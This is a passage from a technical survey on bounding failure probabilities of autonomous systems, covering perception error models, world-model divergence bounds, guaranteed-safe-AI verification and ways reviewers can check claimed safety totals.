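An influential early example of this approach concerns TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) wanted to find the probability that the aircraft either leaves the taxiway, by going more than 8 metres off the centre line, or turns by more than 35 degrees.

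They replaced the camera and the network with tables of errors. They divided distances into five classes and headings into three, and counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 images. It chose the right distance class for 62.39% of the images and the right heading class for 69.99%. The heading table shows how much the second average conceals:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as negative angle | Read as positive angle |
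|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Negative angle | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Positive angle | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

Each row became a random transition in a Markov chain, alongside simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps. The size of the chain depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network.

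The chain treats each reading as a fresh draw that depends only on the aircraft's current position and heading. The two estimates are also drawn independently to keep the model simple, and the images are assumed to be representative, with a distribution that does not change. The first assumption matters most when one wrong turn follows another. In the published model, an aircraft heading straight along the centre line wrongly turns right with probability 0.27, then makes a second right turn, which takes it past the heading limit, with probability 0.037. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.01 for both turns. If low sun lasted through both readings and caused both errors, that probability could be as high as 0.037 with the same tables.

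Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects images likely to cause errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and TaxiNet's accuracy on those rose to 65.78% for distance and 76% for heading. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The model treats the ten images as independent, so it predicts that the system will almost never give up, but ten images of the same difficult scene might all be rejected.

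The table's entries are estimates, so the authors used another tool, FACT, to compute confidence intervals for the final failure probability. FACT could not handle more than four steps within two hours, even though they had left out every transition that never occurred in the data. Leaving out a transition sets its probability to 0, which the data don't establish. TaxiNet never read a negative angle as positive in 2,101 images, but this shows only that the probability of that error is below 0.0014, at 95% confidence. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) used the same heading probabilities with a different distance table, which had only three classes, and added a safety monitor.

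### Interval models of perception

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) model a car that should brake for an obstacle, using an interval model that gives a range for each probability. They divide the distance to the obstacle into cells and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each cell. They then use the union bound to ensure, with the desired confidence, that every interval contains the true probability for its cell.

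To account for variation within a cell, they also fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to the detection probability over all distances, and widen each cell's interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the cell. For the rover, if a cell's average miss probability is at most 0.001 and the fitted curve changes by 0.0012 across the cell, the bound for every distance in the cell is 0.0022. Widening the intervals this way assumes that the true probability varies no more within a cell than the fitted curve does. It also covers only the quantities that define the cells, so a model based on distance does not account for thin poles.

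In a driving simulator, Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images from 500 runs at constant speed. They then ran 500 braking tests, of which 330 ended in a crash. The model with widened intervals gave a range that contained the measured safety probability for every cell size they tried. Without the widening, the range contained it only for small cells. A model that used the estimated probabilities directly, as in the main TaxiNet analysis, never gave a range that contained it. The confidence intervals treat the images as independent, but successive images from one run are likely to resemble each other, so the stated confidence may be too high.

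Peper and colleagues use probability intervals for every estimate a perception system can give, not just "detected" or "missed". In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. Model checking guaranteed success with probability at least 0.58, while the agent succeeded in every run of four validation sets. Small samples explain part of this gap, because an estimate that never occurs in 200 tries could still have a probability as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

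Their stated confidence also needs a correction. The algorithm divides δ among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. With δ = 0.05, each tile's intervals can be wrong with probability up to 0.05, so the union bound gives no useful confidence that the intervals for all 576 tiles are correct. Also dividing δ by the number of tiles would fix this but widen the intervals.

To check whether a model still fits after the environment changes, Peper and colleagues collect new data and compute, for each tile, the probability that the new behaviour lies within the old intervals. The median over all tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original environment and 0 in each of ten altered ones. The median detects such changes well, but their theorem covers only the lowest value over all tiles, since half of the tiles can be worse than the median. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception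 Agents* (2026) continues the work on interval models for agents that cannot observe their true state.

### Conformal bounds that depend on the state

Conformal margins can vary with the state too. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced the idea, and Geng and colleagues developed it further. They divide the states into regions and give each region i its own error rate αᵢ and margin ηᵢ. A run's score for region i is its largest perception error there. If the αᵢ add up to α, then by the union bound a new run stays within all the margins with probability at least 1 − α.

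The rest of the argument is deterministic. A reachability tool computes every state the system could reach if its perception errors stay within the margins. If none of these states is unsafe, the failure probability is at most α. Splitting α among the regions makes each margin somewhat larger, but the margin for a region where the camera works well no longer has to cover errors made elsewhere.

Geng and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. The car estimated its position from blurred images over 90 steps. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, another 1,500 to set the margins, and 2,000 for testing, with α = 0.05. The comparison method uses margins that vary with time. When the total width of the reachable sets is smaller, the prediction of where the car can be is more precise.

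| Method | Total width of the reachable sets | Test runs within the margins | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best margins by time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

The rows for regions use equal αᵢ. Choosing a different αᵢ for each region changed the widths by less than 4%. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% narrower than with the best time-based margins, but verification took more than five times as long. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the tool has to follow each part separately.

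The result is an average over the random starting positions, which ranged from −0.55 to −0.45. So the 95% guarantee would still hold if the margins failed for every start between −0.500 and −0.495 and for no other.

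## Accounting for error in the world model

The proof that the rover collides on at most 2.2% of its drives applies to a short program in which only the camera and the brakes can fail and there is no ice or other traffic. The program is a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. If the real route differs from the model, the rover may collide on more than 2.2% of its drives, even though the proof is correct. A bound on the real rover's collision rate therefore needs an extra term for the difference between the model and the world.

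### A model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful AI systems, and that developers should provide a quantitative guarantee with three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier bounds the probability that, in the world model, the system violates the specification.

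Any of the three can fall short, and the union bound combines the shortfalls:

Pr[harm] ≤ β + D + σ.

Here β is the bound on failure probability that the verifier proves for the model. D bounds the probability that the world departs from the model during the run, and σ bounds the probability of harm that the specification does not count as a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues are most precise about β. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8, where the verifier can measure after a finite time how much it has left unchecked. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the failure probability, the kind proved with program logics, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

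The paper gives a formula for D. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in the world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The paper also ranks world models from 0 to 5, but these levels do not translate into values of ε. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a formally verified abstraction of physical laws is at level 4. The paper gives no formula for σ. It suggests using several specifications, and warns that a system with strong planning abilities may satisfy a rough definition of harm without avoiding the harm itself.

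Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The agency dropped a planned phase of specialised machine-learning research and widened its mathematical toolkit instead, because general AI models had improved so fast (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Part of the programme's original aim was to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged a timely international consensus less likely and made cybersecurity the first application.

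Starting with software makes D easier to control. When an AI system translates code from one language to another, for example, the world model needs only the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. If the environment is a program, the model can be exact, whereas a rover on a street has no exact model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) points out that with an exact model, any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception.

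### What a small error at every step adds up to

The simplest value for D comes from the divergence bound for two processes that run for T steps. Let the one-step error in a state be the total variation distance between the model's and the world's distributions over the next state. If it is at most 0.0001 in every state, then over 1,000 steps

D ≤ 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095,

slightly below the plain sum of 0.1. So even if the verifier proves that the system never fails in the model, the real system may fail on up to 9.5% of runs. Reducing D to 0.001 would take a one-step error of about one in a million.

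Research on reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, has a similar result called the simulation lemma. It bounds how far a policy's total reward in a model can be from its total reward in the world. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof charges for a new error at every step, even on runs that have already diverged. If each step's reward counts 0.1% less than the one before and the one-step error is 0.01, the usual formula allows a difference ten times the largest possible total reward. Their corrected bound is 91% of that maximum, and they construct a model and a world that differ by exactly this much. (They measure one-step error as the sum of all absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, so a reader has to halve their figure before using it here.)

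A world model usually has far fewer states than the world. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) prove the same bound for models that match the world only up to labels such as "crashed" and "not crashed". Whatever move one system makes, the other must be able to make a corresponding move with a probability at most ε lower. The bound then applies to any property that the labels settle within the given number of steps. Under a weaker definition of matching that other researchers have used, the error in the probability of reaching a state can grow to 1 in two steps, however small ε is.

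### Weighting the error by where the system goes

A verifier who knows the world model's error in each state can derive much tighter error bounds than one who knows only the largest one-step error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that progress must come from training better models, not from sharper analysis. That is right if the verifier knows only the largest one-step error.

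Suppose the model has an error of 0.0001 only in states that the system occupies 5% of the time, such as junctions in heavy rain, and an error of 0.000001 everywhere else. Over 1,000 steps, the system spends 50 steps in the poorly modelled states on average, so

D ≤ 50 × 0.0001 + 950 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.006,

about a sixteenth of 0.095.

The verifier can compute the 5% in the model, without measuring where the real system goes. Under a maximal coupling, model and world follow the same path until they first separate, and in state s they separate with probability δ(s), the one-step error there. Adding up the steps gives

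D ≤ Σₛ (average number of visits to s in the model) × δ(s).

The world may behave quite differently from the model after the separation, but D already includes that run as a failure. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version for discounted rewards that also averages the error over the states a policy visits in the model. A model checker can compute the sum by assigning the value δ(s) to each state and finding the average total per run.

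The result applies to only one policy. A new controller that spends half its time in the poorly modelled states would raise D to about 0.05. This is a danger when a planner searches the model for the best policy, because the search may favour states where the model is too optimistic. The verifier also needs a value of δ(s) for rarely visited states. Where nothing is known, δ(s) is 1, and spending one step in 100,000 in such states adds 0.01 over 1,000 steps.

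### Ranges of probability estimated from data

D counts every departure from the model as a failure, although many are harmless. A verifier can avoid this by giving each transition a range of probabilities and computing the worst case over those ranges.

In the docking loop, suppose the data show that each attempt damages the rover with probability between 0.005 and 0.015 and leads to another attempt with probability between 0.25 and 0.33. The worst-case probability of damage is then 0.015/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.022. The divergence bound is much looser, at about 0.077. If the model uses the middle of each range, the one-step error can be as high as 0.045 and the rover makes 1.41 attempts on average, so D is about 0.063, and the model's own failure probability adds 0.014. Most of the bound comes from runs in which the rover only has to try again.

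For larger models, a tool can use robust value iteration, which applies the usual model-checking equations with the permitted probabilities that are worst for the system in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that errors in a learned model can accumulate along a path, so it is not safe to replace the ranges with single best estimates.

The ranges come from counting. The tool records how often the system took an action in a state and how often each next state followed, then computes a confidence interval for each probability. If the system never took that action there, the interval is 0 to 1. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the true probability within

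√(ln(2/γ) / (2N))

of its estimate after N samples, except with probability γ. For systems with continuous states, *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) counts samples of where the system could end up. Those that lie entirely inside a region determine the lower limit, and those that lie at least partly inside determine the upper one.

As with tests in separate cells, the verifier divides the permitted error among all the intervals. For 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.00005. With 10,000 samples per transition, the margin is then 0.023, compared with 0.014 if there were only one transition. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the error only among transitions whose outcome is uncertain, which avoids wasting any on steps that always have the same outcome.

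For rare failures, the choice of confidence interval matters more than the division. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 530 million samples for a margin of 0.0001. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts, gives an upper limit of 0.0001 after about 106,000 samples with no failures.

Even so, the price can be high: the guarantee of only 0.58 that Peper and colleagues obtained took 115,200 position estimates.

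Estimating a separate interval for each transition probability loses information when the probabilities depend on shared parameters. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives is a known mixture of the two channels' reliabilities, and the mixture depends on the rover's position. Suppose the data put the first channel's reliability between 0.90 and 0.94, and the average of the two between 0.85 and 0.87. The second channel's reliability must then be between 0.76 and 0.84. These bounds apply even at a position the rover has never visited, if that position uses only the second channel. A separate interval there would run from 0 to 1.

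Before this step, the method pools the samples of transitions that have the same formula. If 100 junctions have the same camera, it estimates one interval instead of 100, with 100 times the data. Schnitzer and colleagues report substantially tighter estimates than with separate intervals. But finding the best policy against the worst shared values is NP-hard in general, so they enlarge the set of permitted values to one that is easier to search. The guarantee remains valid but becomes looser.

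### Missing variables and changed environments

Every figure so far depends on the model having the right variables and the data coming from the environment where the system will run. Suppose the rover's operator collected all the data in summer and the model has no variable for ice. More summer drives would only narrow the intervals around the wrong values, and the summer data cannot establish any bound below 1 on the model's one-step error in winter. According to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, so it does not apply if the underlying model may shift. Even formally verified software can fail when its model omits relevant variables. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

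They also discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a model down, but it does not supply a value for D. Another is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model that is accurate enough for the plan such a system chooses may not be accurate for everything the system might do, which a guarantee requires.

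Their more practical suggestion is to let the model contain a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier assume the worst one. This suits people and other things whose behaviour nobody can predict precisely. For the rover, suppose the brakes fail up to 5% of the time on ice. If every junction may be icy, the bound is 100 × 0.2 × (0.001 + 0.05) = 1.02, which is useless. If at most two junctions may be icy, it is about 0.042. A conservative set gives a useful total only with limits such as "5%" and "two junctions", and these limits need evidence. The set also covers only the hazards that somebody thought of.

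Testing in many environments can cover hazards that nobody listed. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) considers a drone that flies in changing weather. The method learns an interval model for each of many sampled environments, computes a lower limit on the drone's performance in each, and bounds the risk that it does worse in a new one. In the simplest case, where the performance on each day is known exactly, a policy that meets its target on 59 randomly chosen days misses it on at most 5% of days, with 95% confidence. The failure probability on a new day is then at most 0.05 plus the failure bound that holds when the policy meets its target. Lowering the 5% to 0.1% would take 2,995 days, or more than eight years. The new day must also come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which may not hold if the system changes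 its surroundings. For instance, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

The remaining approach is to check during operation whether the model still fits. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare observations with the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state when the two disagree. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that estimates a learned model's prediction error during use and corrects overconfident safety estimates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for building such checks into the learned models themselves.

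Monitors work well for changes that affect common events. An alarm that goes off at 12 or more obstacles in 30 junctions detects a rise in the obstacle probability from 0.2 to 0.5 about 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Changes in the probability of rare failures are much harder to detect in time. If the brakes' failure probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the first failure comes after 100 obstacles on average, and it is already a collision. The monitor would have to watch something that changes earlier, such as the road temperature, which again requires someone to have thought of ice. The learned model's estimates of its own errors are not always reliable either. *World Action Verifier* (2026) notes that such estimates are least reliable in little-explored situations, where they matter most.

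A monitor also cannot reliably detect a small model error from a single run. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a run comes from the model or the world. Bian and Abate show that an observer who sees the run can guess its source correctly with probability at most 1/2 + D/2, which is less than 55% when D = 0.095. D therefore has to stay in the total.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time and renewing the approval only after another verification. With a one-step error of 0.0001, a period of 100 steps adds about 0.01, compared with 0.095 for 1,000 steps. Ten such periods bring the total back to 0.095, unless the operator uses the data from each period to improve the model before the next.

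## Checking a claimed total

Suppose a reviewer receives a safety case that gives the rover's collision probability as 0.022. Its proof may be thousands of lines long, but the reviewer can find many mistakes without reading it. The reviewer can first establish what the number means, then check the premises, and finally examine the calculation.

### Runs that never end

A partial-correctness bound limits the probability that a program ends badly, while a total-correctness bound also counts runs that never end. The small program that Aguirre and colleagues use to explain error credits returns a wrong value with probability 1/4. It loops forever if n = 3 and k = 1, which has probability 1/8. The partial-correctness bound is therefore 1/4, and the total-correctness bound is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

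The difference can be much larger. A program that loops forever satisfies every partial-correctness claim with a bound of 0. A quick test is whether the claim would still be true if the rover froze at the first junction. If it would, the bound is for partial correctness. Such a bound may be acceptable for collision avoidance, but not for a service that has to answer every request.

The upper bounds from aHL, the expectation calculus and the ordinary version of Eris are all partial-correctness bounds, as is the answer to PRISM's query about `crashed`. A total-correctness bound needs the total version of Eris or a lower bound on the probability of finishing safely. For the rover, the PRISM query `P=? [ F left=0 & !crashed ]` gives about 0.978. Adding the collision probability of 0.0218 gives 1, so these two outcomes account for all the probability. For the small program, the probabilities of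 a right and a wrong answer are 5/8 and 1/4, which leaves 1/8 unaccounted for.

### Starting states, length and number of runs

The figure of 0.022 is for one drive past 100 junctions by a rover that has not yet crashed. The bound for one junction is 0.00022, and for ten drives it is 0.22. An operator who accepts a collision probability of 0.01 per year and makes one drive a day needs a bound of about 0.000027 per drive.

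A reviewer can detect a missing horizon by doubling the length of the route. If the bound doesn't change, it probably covers only one junction. The query also needs checking, because a step limit can make the total too low. On the rover's model, `P=? [ F<=50 crashed ]` counts only collisions in the first 50 steps and gives 0.011, half the correct total.

The reviewer should ask for the failure bound from the worst starting state. A model checker's main figure usually applies only to the initial state specified in the model. A bound averaged over starting positions, like the one for Mountain Car, gives no guarantee for any particular position.

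### Axioms, estimates and claims of independence

Next, the reviewer can list every premise and note whether it is an assumption, an estimate with a confidence level, or a claim of independence. Weakening the premises one at a time shows how much the total depends on each, and the premise with the largest effect needs the best evidence. For the rover with two cameras, dropping the claim that the cameras miss independently raises the bound from 0.00202 to 0.022.

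Proof assistants can produce part of this list. The command `Print Assumptions` in Rocq, or `#print axioms` in Lean, shows the axioms behind a theorem, including any unproved steps. Some axioms are harmless. According to *Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026), Lean's standard library freely assumes a few general principles of mathematics, such as the axiom of choice, which the Rocq version of Iris avoids. An axiom about the camera's error rate would need evidence from tests. If the error rate is instead a condition in the theorem, the command won't list it, so the reviewer must also read the theorem's statement.

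### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration starts from 0 and applies the model's equations repeatedly, so it needs a stopping rule. By default, PRISM stops when the values change by less than 0.000001 between rounds, but this doesn't guarantee that they are close to the correct answer.

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, give an example with a tolerance of 0.05. In one state, an action reaches the target with probability 0.1, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state. Repeating it reaches the target with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A second action leads to the target with probability 0.4. The successive computed values are 0.1, 0.18, 0.4 and 0.42. The last change, 0.02, is below the tolerance, so the tool stops at 0.42, which is 0.08 below the correct value of 0.5. Each further round would remove only a fifth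 of the remaining error.

A smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem when failures are rare. Suppose better components reduce the rover's collision probability to 0.0000005 per junction, or 0.00005 for the route. The first round raises the value at the start of the route from 0 to 0.0000005. With a tolerance of 0.000001, a tool that checks absolute changes stops there and reports a hundredth of the true probability. Measuring the change relative to the value would fix this case but not every case. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that the result can be arbitrarily wrong whatever the tolerance. Value iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the probability of failure, which is the dangerous direction.

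Interval iteration adds a second calculation that starts from 1 and works downwards. The true value always lies between the two, and the tool stops when they are close enough. The upper values can get stuck at 1 if a strategy can cycle between two states, because each state's value keeps the other's at 1. To prevent this, the tool first merges such states into one and keeps only the actions that lead out of the group. PRISM offers interval iteration as an option, and its *Solution methods and options* recommends it for avoiding premature convergence. A reviewer can rerun the query with this option. If the original answer lies outside the new interval, the original calculation stopped too early.

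Hartmanns and Kaminski's method is to guess an upper bound and test it with Park induction. In their example, the first guess is 0.47, which is the lower value of 0.42 plus 0.05. It fails because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.476, which is higher than the guess. After more rounds, the lower value is about 0.474 and the new guess is 0.524. This guess passes because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.524 is about 0.519, which is lower than the guess.

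Rounding can also invalidate a bound, because computers store most fractions only approximately. A safe implementation rounds lower values down and upper values up.

### Certificates for model-checking results

A sound method can still have a faulty description or implementation. Kohlen and colleagues mention that published pseudocode for another sound version of value iteration has an omission, which affects only one of 78 benchmark models. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model checker produce a certificate, a list of numbers that a much simpler program can check.

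For an upper bound on a failure probability, the certificate contains one number per state. The checker applies the model's equations once, using exact fractions, and accepts the certificate if no number rises. Take the docking loop in which the rover can approach normally or slowly. A valid certificate gives 1 for "damaged", 0 for "docked" and 0.0165 for "trying". The checker computes

0.01 + 0.29 × 0.0165 ≈ 0.0148 and 0.005 + 0.695 × 0.0165 ≈ 0.01647.

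Neither value is above 0.0165, so the bound is correct. If the tool had stopped early and reported 0.016, the second expression would give 0.01612 and the checker would reject that bound.

Total correctness requires lower bounds, and checking them requires a second list of numbers. With the reversed check alone, a state that only returns to itself would pass with any value, as in the expectation calculus. The certificate therefore also assigns each state a distance to the target, which must be at least one more than the smallest distance among its possible next states. The looping state's distance must be infinite, because no finite number is at least one more than itself, and the checker allows only the value 0 for a state at infinite distance. If a state offers several actions, the distance rule depends on whether the claim concerns the best or the worst strategy.

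Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved their checker correct in Isabelle, another proof assistant. With a limit of 15 minutes per run, 396 of 447 benchmark problems received a valid certificate from at least one of two methods. Producing a certificate with exact arithmetic typically took at most twice as long as ordinary model checking, while interval iteration took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Plain interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because of rounding. The checks also exposed bugs during development. Models with more than ten million states usually ran out of time.

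*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certification to queries that combine several objectives, including objectives about infinite runs. Assume-guarantee rules also rely on multi-objective queries.

Kohlen and colleagues instead verified the solver. They proved in Isabelle that an implementation of interval iteration, including its low-level code and rounding, returns true lower and upper bounds. On 49 problems with one million to 100 million states, the implementation ran about as fast as unverified versions. But any change to a verified solver needs a new proof, whereas a certificate checker works with any solver that produces certificates in the right form.

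### What stays trusted

| Source of the total | What a machine checks | What the reviewer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Rocq or Lean | every step, with a small program called the kernel | the kernel, the axioms and the formal description of the programming language |
| Proof in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography | each use of a rule, with many logical conditions left to outside solvers | EasyCrypt, the solvers and its description of programs |
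| Model checker with a certificate | the numbers in the certificate, with a verified checker | the code that builds the model, exports it and reads it back in |
| Verified interval iteration | the proof that the solver's code is correct | the parser, the preprocessing and the conversion of probabilities |

In logics built on Iris, a triple is defined inside the logic. As Hostert and colleagues explain, a soundness theorem links that definition to what programs do when they run. The reviewer should ask for the final statement obtained by applying this theorem. That statement mentions only the program, its possible runs and the failure bound, so someone who reads it and the definitions it uses doesn't have to trust the rules of the logic.

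None of these methods checks that the running code matches the verified model. An Eris proof is about a program in a small research language with perfectly random draws. The deployed program may be a separate version in C that uses a pseudorandom number generator. A verified compiler can extend a proof about C code to machine code, but it can't extend a proof from the research language to C. The reviewer can change a constant in the deployed program, such as the maximum number of inputs to a hash function, and see whether anything forces the team to redo the proof. If nothing does, the program could change so that the proof no longer applies, without anyone noticing.

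### Comparing the tools

A reviewer should ask for different evidence depending on the tool. For example, a proof in the expectation calculus should include a function for each loop, and a compositional model check should list the assumptions it used.

| Tool | Input | Human effort | Source of gain over a plain sum | Demand on components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aHL | program and postcondition | conditions for random draws and loop invariants; automatic for some short programs | ordinary reasoning that limits how many failures can occur | one failure bound for every state in the precondition |
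| Expectation calculus | program and quantity to bound | a function for each loop | weighting each state by its probability | a bound for each state, which may vary |
| Error credits | program, often with libraries | an interactive proof | moving credits to outcomes and calls that need them | a price in credits, which may depend on the input |
| Logics of independence | program with separate random draws | an interactive or handwritten proof | multiplying joint failures, and concentration bounds | evidence of independence |
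| Approximate relational logics | real and ideal programs | a coupling | a simpler system to analyse, and advanced composition | a bound on the difference from the ideal |
| Probabilistic model checking | finite model | building the model, and sometimes writing assumptions | exact treatment of overlap and recovery | a probability or range for every transition, including those after a failure |

### Proof effort and proofs written by AI

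Formal proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the correctness proofs of CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Even in Dafny, a programming language with a largely automatic verifier, users often have to write loop invariants and other hints. The tool dafny-annotator tries to add these with a language model.

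AI systems can now do much of this work. An early account, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, reports that the coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project.

*Iris in Lean* describes how a team of AI agents translated the total-correctness logic of Eris from Rocq to Lean, producing a first version within a few days. The agents already had the definitions and a working proof to follow. A search up to December 2026 found no other published AI-written proofs in a probabilistic program logic. It is therefore still unclear how well AI can find a failure bound for a new program and prove it in such a logic.

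De Medeiros and colleagues then extended the translated logic to continuous distributions, using Lean's mathematical library. They verified a program that draws numbers from a normal distribution and proved that it terminates with probability 1. They also proved four bounds on the probability that a draw is far from zero, in under 300 lines total. For a distance of three standard deviations, the bounds are about 0.27, 0.11, 0.011 and 0.0030, while the true probability is 0.0027. All four bounds are correct, but the weakest is about 90 times the strongest.

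A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof, but this doesn't protect against a wrong statement. For example, a precondition that no state satisfies makes every triple true with a failure bound of 0, so the reviewer should ask for an example of a state that satisfies the precondition. The reviewer can also break the program on purpose. If the rover's brakes always fail, a collision is almost certain on a route with 100 junctions, and any proof of the 0.022 bound should fail.
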